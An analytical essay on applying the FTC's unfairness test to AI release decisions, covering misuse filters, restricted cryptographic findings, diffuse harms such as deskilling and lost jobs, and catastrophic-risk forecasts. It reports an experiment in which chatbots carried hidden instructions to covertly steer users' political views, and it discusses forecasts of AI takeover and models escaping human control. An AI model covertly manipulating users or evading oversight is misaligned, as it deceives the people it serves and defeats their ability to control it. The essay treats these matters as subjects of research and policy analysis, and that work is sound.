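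*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argues that the size of AI's risks depends on how companies build and protect their models, so there are options besides accepting a fixed danger or giving up the technology. This argument is close to the rule drawn from Ohlhausen's statement. Here the specific change is a better filter, which requires a delay. Customers keep their current models, so they lose only the improvement the next model would have brought, and only during the delay.

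To finish the comparison, Anthropic would need to estimate how much misuse the better filter would prevent and how much its customers would gain from the new model in the meantime. It would also need a clearer condition for ending the pause than "until the filters improve," which is as vague as the order in *LabMD*. A better condition would be based on a test result, such as the share of expert attackers who fail to get dangerous help within a fixed number of hours.

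Some of Amodei's reasons fall outside the test. He hopes that Anthropic's example will push competitors to adopt better practices, which he calls a "Race to the Top". He opposes a complete halt to development partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Either could be a good reason for a company to act, but neither is an injury to consumers from the product under review or an ordinary benefit to consumers or competition. A developer relying on such reasons should state them separately, so that readers can see whether the decision would have been the same without them.

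### The cryptographic findings

The third decision concerned weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI had already found in cryptography, the mathematics that protects bank transfers and private messages. The companies had told the US government about the weaknesses, and the New York Times reported that the National Security Agency had asked both companies to pause their research in the field. In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026), published on 5 December, the companies did not announce a pause but said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks.

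The strongest reason for this restriction is that the people at risk cannot avoid the harm. A bank's customers cannot replace the encryption in its software, and the bank itself may need months or years to do so. If the companies published a working attack while others were still preparing, criminals could use it. A delay gives engineers time to protect customers.

The companies also said that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public, which makes the case under the first element less clear. If nobody could exploit the weaknesses soon, the restriction has to be justified by what attackers might do later, perhaps by building on the findings. The agency's request does not show an injury either. National security may be a good reason to keep a secret, but Section 5(n) does not let public policy substitute for an injury.

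Secrecy also does harm, because engineers cannot fix a weakness they don't know about. The companies can avoid much of that harm by telling the people who maintain the affected systems before they tell anyone else. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026), supported careful disclosure but argued against slowing the research, because nobody can assume that discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. If she is right, the restriction protects people only until someone else finds the same weaknesses, so the companies should use that time to help engineers repair the affected systems.

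## Can the test count harms that are spread thinly?

Small losses to many people can add up to a substantial injury, as they did in *Orkin*. A practice that costs 50 million people $2 each does $100 million of damage, about thirteen times the extra revenue Orkin collected.

It is harder to prove who caused the loss. Orkin's accounts showed who had paid more and how much, and nobody else could have raised those fees. Suppose instead that 50 million people each waste $2 on bad purchases because product reviews have become less reliable. Five companies' models wrote some of the reviews, and people wrote others. The losses still total $100 million, but that figure doesn't show how much any one company's model caused. This is a diffuse harm, one spread so thinly, or over so many causes, that it is hard to trace to one product.

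AI could cause diffuse harms such as shifts in political opinion, weaker skills, lost job openings and declining trust in what people read. For each of these harms, a different part of the unfairness test is hard to meet.

### Political opinion

Many people worry that a company could secretly instruct its chatbot to steer users' political views. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested such instructions on 3,160 registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota. Participants had four weeks to get used to a specially built chatbot. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot had hidden instructions to argue against their view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. The other participants' chatbot had no such instructions,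 and some of them had a single openly persuasive conversation at the end.

The open conversation moved support for a payment of $1,500 a month by 21 percentage points, while eight weeks of covert argument moved it by about 1 point, too little to distinguish from no effect. On a broader three-question scale, the covert effect was just detectable, at about a tenth the size of the open one. The chatbot had few chances to argue, raising basic income in only about 3.4 percent of conversations. Forty percent of the group never encountered the subject, even though the researchers had added economic news and suggested topics to make it come up more often.

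Multiplying the result by a large number of users makes it look important but not more reliable. A 1-point shift among 50 million users would change 500,000 people's positions. But the estimate's margin of error runs from 1.6 points in the opposite direction to 3.7 points in the intended one, which is anything from 800,000 people moved the opposite way to 1.85 million moved the intended way. To distinguish a 1-point shift from zero, a study would need roughly 19,000 participants, more than seven times as many as this one had.

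Even a precise estimate would not establish an injury. Someone who hears an argument and changes their mind has not lost money or health. If such changes decide an election, the harm falls on citizens, many of whom never used the chatbot, so it is hard to call it an injury to consumers.

Covert persuasion is easier to trace to one developer, at least in principle, because a hidden instruction belongs to a particular company. Velez and colleagues suggest that outside auditors could find such an instruction by sending a chatbot the same questions over time and checking whether its answers become more political. Researchers can also compare products. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) tested seven models from four developers on 19,145 people and found that Claude models were the most persuasive and Grok the least.

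Users may struggle to protect themselves. In the eight-week experiment, people with the covert chatbot were slightly more likely to consider it biased and less willing to recommend it, but they used it about as much as everyone else. Labels may not help either. In an experiment on more than 1,500 Americans, labelling policy messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive, although most participants believed the labels (Hedrih, 2026, *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages doesn’t stop people from believing*).

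Deception would be a better claim against a company that did this. If the company had advertised its chatbot as impartial, users who relied on the chatbot for political information could argue that the company had misled them about something important. Nobody would have to measure the effect on votes.

### Skills

The evidence on skills is closer to what the test requires, because researchers can give AI to some people at random and then measure how everyone performs without it. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) summarises one such experiment in high-school mathematics. Students with an unrestricted chatbot did better in practice sessions than students who never had AI, but did worse afterwards when working without help. An AI tutor designed to guide students through the work largely removed this harm.

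*Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026), a much larger trial, found a benefit among 7,200 students in 55 science, technology, engineering and mathematics classes. Instructors designed the AI tools for their own classes, and the researchers judged learning by assessments taken without AI, such as supervised paper exams. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026), another randomised experiment, found no evidence that using AI on a task harmed people's later performance without it.

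Together, these results suggest that the effect on skills depends heavily on how the product works, which makes the rule drawn from Commissioner Ohlhausen's statement easier to apply. A developer could compare a chatbot that gives students the answer at once with a version that offers hints first. If the hints prevented most of the harm, the developer could make them the default for students and let everyone else keep the quick answers.

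It is less clear that the harm lasts. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* cautions that the experiments do not establish a durable loss of skill. The best-known workplace evidence is a study of colonoscopies. After clinics introduced AI assistance, experienced doctors working without it detected adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, at a rate of 22.4 percent, down from 28.4 percent. If the AI caused this, the injured consumers were patients, who could hardly have avoided the harm. But *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) notes that the study covered only nineteen doctors, that the patients seen before and after AI was introduced differed in ways that affect detection, and that other measures did not decline significantly.

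People can protect their skills by practising without AI, so it is hard to show that they could not reasonably avoid losing them. But they have to know when to practise, and *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) points out that users must judge for themselves whether the help leaves them enough practice. In a logic-puzzle experiment reported in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people asked for help more often when they had to give up less to get it, and those who asked did worse after it was gone, though some of them may have been weaker at puzzles to begin with. If an adult understands the risk and prefers to save time, the harm normally counts as reasonably avoidable under the test. A student has less freedom to choose if her classmates all use AI for graded homework, because giving it up alone could lower her marks.

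### Jobs

In November 2026 the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US, a nonprofit that helps workers adapt to AI, published a report on missing white-collar jobs. According to *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026), the United States has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than it would have if growth had continued as it did from 2005 to 2019. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers found that employers were failing to hire people rather than laying them off.

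*AI is plowing through the workplace* (Boak, 2026) reports that RAISE US's partners include Anthropic, the OpenAI Foundation, Microsoft and Amazon, so opponents of AI did not write this report. But the 1.5 million is the difference between an actual number and a projected one, and the researchers acknowledge that higher interest rates and the end of a pandemic hiring boom may explain part of it.

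Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, made a more informative comparison using payroll records for millions of workers. They ranked occupations by how much of the work AI could do. From November 2022 to June 2026, employment among people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew by about 10 percent in the rest. Their employment in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81). Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

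The gap remained when Brynjolfsson and colleagues left out technology firms and controlled for interest rates, which makes AI a more plausible cause. But it shrank when they controlled for education, and some of the trends began before ChatGPT appeared. The researchers call their findings descriptive and do not claim to have shown that AI caused the gap.

The individual losses can be large. *Graduating Into Disruption* (Orr, Tucker and Warren, 2026) ranks college majors by the AI exposure of the jobs their graduates usually take. *AI Created Recession-Like Job Market for Some New Grads* (Palmer, 2026) reports that for the most exposed majors, such as computer science and accounting, the likelihood of initial employment has fallen by five percentage points and initial earnings by 13 percent since ChatGPT's release. This harm is diffuse because nobody can say which rejected applicants would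 have got jobs without AI, or whose model was responsible.

The graduates could not easily have avoided the harm, because someone who finished a four-year degree in 2025 probably started it more than a year before ChatGPT came out. But a rejected applicant was trying to sell her work, so she is hard to describe as an injured consumer. Herrine notes that regulators have recently used their power over unfair practices to protect gig workers and small businesses that borrow money. Those people were at least buying something from the companies involved, whereas the applicant may never have dealt with an AI developer.

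Weighing the benefits also works against her. If an employer uses AI to cut costs and uses the savings to lower prices, the change that put her out of work counts as a benefit to consumers. And if one developer withheld its model, the employer could probably buy a similar one from a rival.

### Trust in what people read

Readers are consumers in many places where trust matters, such as shops, news sites and review sites, and they may lose time as well as money. In the Apple case, Commissioner Wright valued half an hour of a customer's time at $11.95. At that rate, spending ten extra minutes a year checking whether things are genuine would cost each reader about $4, and 50 million readers about $200 million.

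The ten minutes are an assumption, because there is very little evidence on how much trust people have lost or how much that harms them. In *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) ran an experiment on how 1,800 people in the United States and Britain judge political campaigns that use AI to contact voters. That is a much narrower question than whether AI has made people doubt what they read.

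Attribution is also very difficult because most text does not show which model, if any, wrote it. A reader may become suspicious after seeing news reports about fakes, even if she has never seen a fake herself. Checking a claim may protect her from a particular mistake, but no reader can make reviews or news reliable again on her own. The FTC has a better chance with narrow cases, such as a company that publishes fake reviews, where it can identify the text, the seller and the people who lost money.

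### Should the test protect more than choice?

Herrine argues that the unfairness test could protect people from more kinds of harm than its usual interpretation suggests. He blames that interpretation on the officials who took over the FTC under President Reagan. They assumed that well-informed customers would discipline companies by shopping elsewhere, so the agency should mostly make sure people had the information they needed. Herrine calls this idea "consumer sovereignty" and points out that nothing in Section 5(n) requires it, but concedes that some phrases in the 1980 statement support it.

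He proposes that regulators ask whether companies are using their greater power to pursue their own interests at consumers' expense, which he calls domination. Injury would then include harm to interests that other laws already protect, even if nobody had lost money. In a case against Kochava, a company that sold location data from people's phones, a federal court in Idaho looked to privacy law and accepted that an invasion of privacy could be an injury.

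Herrine would treat avoidability as a matter of degree. Regulators would consider what people knew, how many alternatives they had, and how hard it was to switch. When weighing benefits, regulators would not need to put a price on everything and could give priority to people with little money or few options.

This interpretation would help most with covert persuasion. A company that secretly steers millions of users has the kind of power that worries Herrine, whether or not they lose any money. It would also help a student who would be at a disadvantage as the only one in her class without AI. It would do much less for the job applicant, who still isn't a consumer, and it would not solve the attribution problem. Herrine himself insists that regulators must produce evidence of injury and show that stopping a practice would not make things worse.

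Herrine's critics can reply that Congress narrowed the test because it did not want commissioners to decide which interests deserved protection. The fight over children's advertising began with officials who thought they were protecting vulnerable people from powerful companies. Herrine answers that existing laws would guide the commissioners and that Congress can overrule their decisions. He also thinks the reaction to the advertising proposal was a "perfect storm" that regulators should not expect every time they do something controversial.

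Herrine's answer is persuasive for privacy, which many statutes protect, but much less so for political opinion. Commissioners appointed by the president would have to decide when a change in voters' views was an injury, and they might be quicker to find one when the change hurt the president's party.

Courts may not allow such a wide interpretation. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau enforces nearly the same test against financial companies. In 2023 a federal judge in Texas stopped the bureau from treating discrimination as unfair, because Congress had not clearly given it power over a question of such economic and political significance. Herrine calls the judge's reasoning confused, but a judge who agreed with it would be very unlikely to let the FTC use the word "unfair" to regulate political persuasion or national employment.

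### Better evidence or a different law?

The test doesn't cover lost jobs mainly because its wording requires injury to consumers. Even if the FTC could prove that one model had eliminated a million jobs, it would still have to explain why job applicants are consumers. The wording is also the main obstacle to covering changes in political opinion, because a changed mind is hard to describe as an injury. For loss of skills and trust, the larger problem is missing evidence. The wording is less of an obstacle there because students and readers are often consumers, and a court could recognise the cost of repeating a course or buying a worthless product.

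Developers could collect some of that evidence. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) proposes giving an AI checking tool to teams in random order and measuring how well they work without it. Every team eventually gets the tool, and the teams still waiting are the comparison group. A large developer has enough users to run such a trial alone. But many people use several companies' models, so developers would learn more by agreeing on common tests and having an independent body combine the results.

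Pooled results would show the industry's total effect more easily than each company's share of it. California's supreme court faced a similar problem in *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), in which a woman blamed her cancer on a drug her mother had taken during pregnancy. She could not identify the manufacturer, so the court allowed her to seek damages from several companies in proportion to their market shares. That was reasonable because the companies had made the drug to the same formula. AI models differ much more, as the experiments on persuasion showed, so a developer's share of users may be a poor guide to its share of the harm.

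Trials would be less useful for measuring effects on jobs because employers compete. If a firm with AI takes customers from a firm without it, both may change how many people they hire, and comparing them no longer shows what would have happened without the technology.

Many states still use the broader cigarette rule, and one of them could apply it to covert political persuasion without proving that the injury outweighed the benefits. But the state would have to connect a harm to the company it was suing. Florida faces the same difficulty with its claims that ChatGPT weakens users' thinking.

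Legislatures can act without tracing a harm to one company. Irwin and Brown report that Gene Sperling, who advised three Democratic presidents on the economy, wants to use revenue from AI's productivity gains to create jobs in caregiving, education and public services. That would help an unemployed graduate whether she was out of work because of AI or high interest rates. For political persuasion, a law could require companies to disclose any instruction for a chatbot to favour one side, so officials would not need to estimate how many minds the chatbot had changed.

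A developer deciding on a release can count injuries that the FTC cannot, including lost jobs. But withholding a model will save few jobs if employers can buy a similar one elsewhere. The developer has much more control over how its product affects people's skills, and it can test a version that offers hints before it releases one that gives the answers.

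## Can the test handle harms that have not happened?

Section 5(n) covers a practice that "is likely to cause" substantial injury, so the FTC can act before anyone is harmed. A developer deciding on a release is also acting before any harm has occurred, and the harms it fears most, such as an engineered pandemic or a model that escapes human control, may never happen. Such a catastrophe might be easy to trace to one product, unlike lost skills or lost jobs, but nobody knows how probable it is.

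The 1980 statement rules out speculative harm but accepts a significant risk, and neither it nor the statute puts a number on the risk.

### How likely is "likely"?

The fullest argument over the word "likely" came in the LabMD case, because the only outsider proven to have downloaded the exposed patient file was Tiversa, the company that reported it. In November 2015 the FTC's chief administrative law judge, D. Michael Chappell, dismissed the case. According to the FTC, he found that its lawyers had proved at best the "possibility" of harm, not its probability. He also rejected a broader theory that every patient whose data LabMD held was at risk of a future breach. JD Supra's *ALJ Issues Sweeping Decision Dismissing FTC’s Action Against LabMD* quotes his view that liability for a theoretical risk "would require unacceptable speculation".

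The commissioners reversed the administrative law judge's LabMD decision in 2016. They said that he had wrongly taken "likely" to mean highly probable, and that the agency should weigh an injury's probability together with its seriousness. Inside Privacy's *FTC LabMD's Data Security Practices Violated the FTC Act* quotes their conclusion that the threat of a very serious injury can make a practice unfair "even if the likelihood of the injury occurring is low". They relied partly on the tractor case against International Harvester, which they called "the quintessential unfairness case", according to WilmerHale's *LabMD Opinion Reverses ALJ Decision*. But they didn't need such a broad rule to decide against LabMD, because, as the FTC announced at the time, they found that the harm was both likely and large.

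LabMD appealed and asked for a stay, which would suspend the order during the appeal. By then it had no employees and less than $5,000 in cash. In November 2016 the Eleventh Circuit granted the stay, partly because it doubted the commissioners' reading of "likely". The judges consulted the same dictionaries as the FTC. They accepted that "likely" need not mean a high probability, but thought that "probable" and "reasonably expected" both demanded more than the agency did. They did not read "likely" "to include something that has a low likelihood".

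That opinion was preliminary, and the judges only had to find that LabMD had raised a serious legal question. The same court threw out the order for vagueness in 2018 but declined to decide how far the FTC can go without evidence of demonstrable harm (Langer and Kennedy, 2018, *The LabMD Decision Reins In the FTC's Authority*). In 2016 courts still deferred to an agency's reasonable interpretation of an unclear statute, but the Supreme Court ended that practice in 2024, so the FTC's reading may now be harder to defend.

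The judges' reading probably fits ordinary English better, but it has an odd result. Suppose one model has a 60 percent chance of causing $10 million in fraud, and another has a 1 percent chance of causing a million deaths. On the judges' reading, only the first is "likely" to cause injury. The second doesn't meet the test's first element, so nobody weighs its expected toll of 10,000 deaths against its benefits. The formula in *Wyndham*, which multiplies probability by size, would count both. A company that uses the test for its own decisions isn't bound by the word "likely", and it should weigh the second model's risk too.

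### D-Link: flaws without a victim

In *Federal Trade Commission v. D-Link Systems, Inc.*, the FTC alleged that D-Link's internet routers and home security cameras had well-known flaws, including passwords built into the software, which attackers could exploit with widely available tools. Judge James Donato of the Northern District of California dismissed the unfairness claim in September 2017. The FTC had not identified a single customer whose camera or personal data an intruder had reached, and he thought its allegations amounted to "a mere possibility of injury at best". He found the lack of identified victims more striking because the FTC had told him that it had investigated thoroughly and that the flaws dated from 2011. He contrasted the case with Wyndham's breaches, which had led to millions of dollars in fraud.

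Donato let the FTC try again and suggested it argue that people who buy a device less secure than the seller promised have arguably lost money. Small losses to many buyers can be substantial. The parties settled in 2019, so no court ruled on that theory. It would be a strange basis for judging a dangerous AI model, because it measures harm by how much buyers overpaid. A subscriber who paid $20 for an unsafe model has overpaid by at most $20, even if the model could kill many people.

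Donato had good reason to count the years without reported harm against the FTC. If many households use a flawed camera for six years and nobody reports a break-in, break-ins are probably uncommon, although some victims never notice. A clean record is much weaker evidence about a disaster that would strike everyone at once, because each year is then a single trial. If such a disaster had a 39 percent chance of happening each year, six years would still pass without one about one time in twenty. The years since ChatGPT appeared therefore can't rule out even a large annual risk of catastrophe, and a new model has no record to examine.

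### Twelve accidents and 1.3 million tractors

The commissioners' favourite precedent is the FTC's *In the Matter of International Harvester Company* (1984), which is also the main source for the facts here. On the company's gasoline tractors, the fuel tank sat in front of the driver, above and behind the engine. Heat could build up pressure in the tank, and if the cap came off while the tractor was hot or running, fuel could shoot as high as 20 feet and catch fire. Engineers called this "fuel geysering".

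International Harvester had known about the problem for decades. It wrote to its dealers in 1958 and changed the operating manual in 1963, according to Quimbee's *In the Matter of International Harvester Co*. The manuals told drivers not to remove the cap from a hot or running tractor but did not explain what could happen if they did. Many farmers ignored the advice. One testified that his tank hissed several times a day, so he would lean forward and loosen the cap until the noise stopped. He was later in a geysering accident. Even the company's engineers commonly took the caps off during tests.

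The commissioners counted about 1.3 million tractors and twelve accidents with injuries over more than forty years, about one for every 108,000 tractors. One person died and eleven suffered burns, some of them disfiguring. The true number may have been higher, since Farm Show, a farming magazine, reported that a law firm had a list of more than 100 people in such accidents. A lawyer's list is not a neutral count, but even 100 accidents would be fewer than one for every 10,000 tractors.

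In 1980 the company finally gave an effective warning. It wrote to 630,000 tractor operators, advertised the danger, and offered a free new fuel cap. The campaign cost about $2.8 million, a little over $2 for each tractor the company had made. The commissioners had "no doubt" that the injuries justified a warning. They added that a clear sentence in the manual, which would have cost far less, might have been enough.

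The costs and benefits were closer than the commissioners made them sound. The campaign cost about $233,000 for each recorded accident, and a campaign in 1980 could prevent only later accidents. But the commissioners declined to put an exact price on an injury or a life. They said they would give consumers the benefit of the doubt in close cases about physical safety, though they would not make a company spend millions to prevent a minor injury such as a bruised elbow.

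Whether drivers could reasonably avoid the harm was also in dispute, since any driver could have prevented the accident by leaving the cap alone. The commissioners replied that people have to understand why a precaution matters, not just what it is. A farmer cannot reasonably avoid a fire if he thinks loosening the cap is merely bad practice and has no idea that it could start one.

The FTC found the company's silence unfair but issued no order. The company had already warned its customers and switched to diesel tractors, so an order would have achieved nothing.

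### Rare for each user, or rare altogether?

The accidents in *International Harvester* were improbable for each tractor, but across 1.3 million tractors somebody was almost certain to get hurt, and by the time of the case twelve accidents had already injured people. Even the Eleventh Circuit's judges could have called injury "likely". The case is therefore a good precedent for AI harms that are rare for each user but common across all users, rather than for disasters that are very unlikely to happen at all. If a model has 100 million users and seriously injures one in a million of them each year, it will injure about 100 people a year, and the developer cannot dismiss those injuries by pointing to the low rate.

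A single catastrophe is different because a large number of users doesn't make it nearly certain. A release with a one-in-a-thousand chance of leading to a pandemic probably never will. *International Harvester* doesn't settle how the FTC should treat that risk.

A dissenter from the opinion accused the majority of requiring actual injuries when the law requires only a risk of injury. The majority answered that risk was the issue, and that forty years of accidents were the best measure of it. Without such experience, the majority said, the agency would use the best indirect evidence it could find. But it could not rely on a risk "divorced from any measure of the probability of occurrence", because everyone is always at some risk from everything. The FTC had occasionally acted on indirect evidence before. In a 1973 settlement with Philip Morris, it objected to the distribution of free razor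 blades in a way that could let small children get hold of them.

For AI, indirect evidence includes laboratory tests and near misses such as OpenAI's intrusion at Hugging Face. An analyst can also divide a disaster into steps, estimate the probability of each, and multiply the results. For a biological attack, the steps might be that someone tries, the filter fails, the model gives decisive help, and the attack works. But the errors multiply too. If each of the four estimates could be three times too high or too low, the final answer could be wrong by a factor of 81 in either direction. All four estimates will rarely be that far off in the same direction, but the final answer can easily be wrong by a factor of ten.

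### How far apart are the forecasts?

In November 2026 Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who had recently joined the OpenAI Foundation's board, gave the Hinton Lectures in Toronto. He began with what he called his most important sentence, that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes his definition of a takeover, in which AI systems pursuing their own goals would run the world as people do today, and anyone who wanted to stop them would be as helpless as one person trying to stop the US military.

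A few days later, Christiano said he saw "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk" of an AI takeover over the next year, and significantly more if developers raced ahead without precautions (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). He was speaking for himself, not for the board. In the same interview, he said that no single current approach had better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*).

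Other forecasters have given much lower figures, though mostly before the latest advances. Yann LeCun, when he was Meta's chief AI scientist, put the chance that AI would wipe out humanity below 0.01 percent, lower than the chance of an asteroid strike doing so. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, AI specialists gave a median of 3 percent for human extinction caused by AI by 2100. Superforecasters, who have excellent records of forecasting ordinary questions, gave 0.38 percent. The two groups debated for months, but their estimates hardly moved closer together.

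These figures aren't directly comparable, since Christiano's takeover need not kill everyone and his estimate covers only one year. The shorter period makes the gap wider, because his one-year figure for AI is far above the superforecasters' figure for the rest of the century. Both groups in the tournament also expected AI to reach a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad much later than 2025, when it did. People who misjudged AI's progress may have misjudged its dangers too. This is a reason to trust the low estimates less, but it doesn't prove the high ones right, because a capable system won't necessarily try to take over.

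The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2024 that estimates of extinction risk from AI are too unreliable to guide policy, because there are no past cases to count and no tested theory to calculate from. If the FTC offered Christiano's 10 percent as evidence, a company's lawyers would say much the same about it, since federal judges may exclude an expert opinion that lacks a reliable method. They would add that he was forecasting the whole industry's risk. A release decision depends on how much one model adds to that risk, which he did not estimate.

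A developer can sometimes act sensibly without settling the argument. Under the Hand formula from negligence law, a safeguard is worth having if it reduces the expected loss by more than it costs. If the safeguard costs $100 million and the disaster would cost $1 trillion, it has to reduce the probability by at least 0.01 percentage points. Someone who puts the risk at 10 percent only has to believe that the safeguard removes a thousandth of the danger, while someone who puts it at 0.01 percent has to believe that it removes all of it. Both would probably pay for a safeguard that costs $1 million, which is roughly why *International Harvester* was easy to decide. The forecasts matter most when the only effective precaution is expensive, such as withholding a model.

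### When the worst case takes over the calculation

The Hand formula also requires a numerical estimate of the loss. The economist Martin Weitzman argued in a 2009 paper on climate change that the expected loss from some risks has no limit.

Suppose, as a simplified example, that there is a 1-in-100 chance of a disaster that costs $1 billion, a 1-in-1,000 chance of one that costs $10 billion, and so on, with each disaster ten times as costly and one-tenth as likely as the one before. Each adds $10 million to the expected loss, so the total keeps growing for as long as larger disasters remain possible. If each were instead one-hundredth as likely as the one before, the total would never pass about $11 million. Statisticians call the first pattern "fat-tailed".

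Weitzman's own argument relies on two further points. The first is that a lost dollar hurts more as people get poorer. Let *C* be society's future consumption as a share of today's, and let *η* measure how quickly the value of an extra dollar rises as consumption falls. Apart from any discount for time, the amount that society should give up now to secure one more unit of future consumption is then

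E[C^(−η)]

where E means the average over all possible futures, weighted by probability. The second point is that people have limited data, so they don't know how widely the possible outcomes are spread. If they knew the spread, and the logarithm of *C* followed the familiar bell curve, this average would be finite. When they have to estimate the spread, extreme collapses become more probable than the bell curve implies. As *C* approaches zero, the harm then grows faster than the probability shrinks, and the average becomes infinite. More data makes the tail thinner but never removes the problem.

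Taken literally, the result would require society to give up nearly everything to avoid a slight chance of ruin. Weitzman didn't recommend that, and instead set a limit on how bad the worst outcome could be. This makes the answer finite, but it depends heavily on the limit, and he saw no objective way to choose one. He concluded that people should be much less confident in cost-benefit studies of catastrophes.

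The climate economist William Nordhaus replied that the result holds only under special assumptions. The formula treats a fall to zero consumption as infinitely bad, so society would pay any price to remove even a tiny chance of it. But people accept small risks of death every day, and governments don't spend everything they have on deflecting asteroids. If there is a limit to how bad ruin can be, or if the probability of extreme outcomes falls fast enough as they get worse, ordinary cost-benefit analysis works again.

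Nordhaus is right that an infinite answer is useless for choosing a policy. This is especially true for AI, because a powerful model might also prevent a catastrophe, for instance by helping to stop a natural pandemic. If both the harm and the benefit of a release are infinite, subtracting one from the other gives no answer. But a milder version of Weitzman's warning still applies. When one unlikely outcome dominates the total, a developer can reach almost any conclusion by adjusting a few assumptions about it, and a company that wants to release its model will be tempted to adjust them in its favour.

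### Precaution

One alternative is to act against a grave danger before anyone can measure it. Governments adopted a mild version of this rule in the Rio Declaration at a 1992 United Nations conference. It bars them from using a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. Stronger versions forbid an activity until its supporters show that it is safe.

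Under a precautionary approach, a low or unknown probability of harm no longer ends the inquiry, which addresses the problem the Eleventh Circuit's reading creates. Precaution also accounts for irreversibility, since a developer can still release a model after holding it back for three months but cannot recall weights it has published. The mild version of precaution is close to what the commissioners did in 1984, when they gave consumers the benefit of the doubt.

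The strong version of the precautionary principle has a serious flaw, as the law professor Cass Sunstein has long argued. It forbids every option, because doing nothing is risky too. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany closed nuclear plants as a precaution, and coal plants replaced much of the lost power. The economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschênes and Akshaya Jha found that deaths from the resulting air pollution accounted for much of the policy's cost. Withholding an AI model could likewise leave software flaws unrepaired or delay a useful drug.

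### A fixed limit

When Christiano joined OpenAI's board in September, he wrote that the industry was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control "to an acceptable level" (Gibbs, 2026, *AI accident is most likely reason you will die*). No US law sets an acceptable level of AI risk, but regulators of other dangerous technologies do have figures. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses a benchmark of one case of serious core damage per 10,000 years of reactor operation. Aviation regulators expect a system failure that could destroy an airliner to happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours.

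A fixed limit keeps hopeful forecasts of a product's benefits out of the decision and gives engineers a clear target. The drawback is that it holds a model that could cure diseases to the same standard as one that writes slightly better advertisements.

The limit also has to cover all developers together. Suppose society accepts a 1-in-10,000 chance of an AI catastrophe each year, and five companies each release four models a year. If they share the allowance equally, each release may add a risk of only 1 in 200,000. A company that used the full allowance for every model would use 20 times its share.

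Measurement is the biggest difficulty. To show by testing alone that a failure happens less than once in 200,000 attempts, a developer would need about 600,000 independent trials without a failure, and nobody can run trials of a real catastrophe. Aircraft engineers instead combine the known failure rates of parts and add backups that are unlikely to fail together. An AI model has no comparable list of parts, and an attacker who beats one filter may beat the backup with the same trick. Even in nuclear power, estimates can be too optimistic. The world's power reactors have run for about 20,000 reactor-years, and five cores have melted, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. That is one for every 4,000 reactor-years, although the count includes older and foreign designs that American regulators never approved.

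### Making the developer prove it

The unfairness test puts the burden of proof on the FTC, while drug law puts it on the manufacturer. In 1937 a liquid medicine made with a poisonous solvent killed more than 100 Americans, and the next year Congress required manufacturers to show that new drugs were safe before selling them. Companies now test a drug on a small group of volunteers before testing it on larger groups.

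The same duty would give AI developers a strong reason to produce the evidence that the FTC lacked in *D-Link*. They know their models best, control access to them, and earn the revenue from them. Under the present burden of proof, a developer that runs fewer tests leaves the FTC with less evidence to use against it. If the developer had to show that a release was safe, missing tests would delay it.

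Proof is expensive, and a large company can afford it more easily than a start-up, so requiring it could reduce competition. People also suffer while they wait for a useful product. And a company that writes its own proof may write it badly, so someone without a stake in the release has to examine it. Boeing's safety analysis of the 737 MAX assumed that pilots would respond correctly within seconds if a flight-control system malfunctioned, and the aviation regulator had left much of the checking to Boeing's own employees. Two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people.

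The duty to show safety also needs a standard of proof. The commissioners observed in 1984 that there is "no such thing as a totally safe product", and a developer that had to rule out every danger could never release anything. The drug regulator instead weighs a medicine's risks against its benefits for the patients who will take it, which works because trials show how often each side effect occurs. No such count exists for an AI catastrophe, so the duty works best with a fixed limit on how much risk the developer may add. The developer must then delay the release until it can show that the added risk is below the limit.

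## What would a release procedure built on the test look like?

No statute, court ruling or FTC order sets out a procedure for releasing an AI capability. The one described here is constructed from the three elements of the unfairness test, plus what a developer needs to choose among several options before any harm occurs.

### An attempt to measure unfairness in lending

The closest published attempt to make the test measurable is about lending. In *Algorithmic UDAP*, Gillis, Stacy and colleagues (2025) asked how the ban on unfair practices would apply to a lender whose software approves one group of applicants more often than another. (UDAP stands for unfair or deceptive acts or practices.) They compared the unfairness test with disparate impact, the usual legal approach to unintended discrimination in lending. Under that approach, a lender may have to replace a neutral-looking rule that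 disproportionately harms a protected group if a less discriminatory rule would serve its business about as well.

The researchers used three public datasets: American census records from 1994, German credit records, and mortgage applications from Boston. For each dataset, they assembled between 250 and 464 prediction models, all nearly as accurate as the best they could find. They scored every model on its accuracy and on the gap in approval rates between men and women in the German data, or between white and non-white people in the other two.

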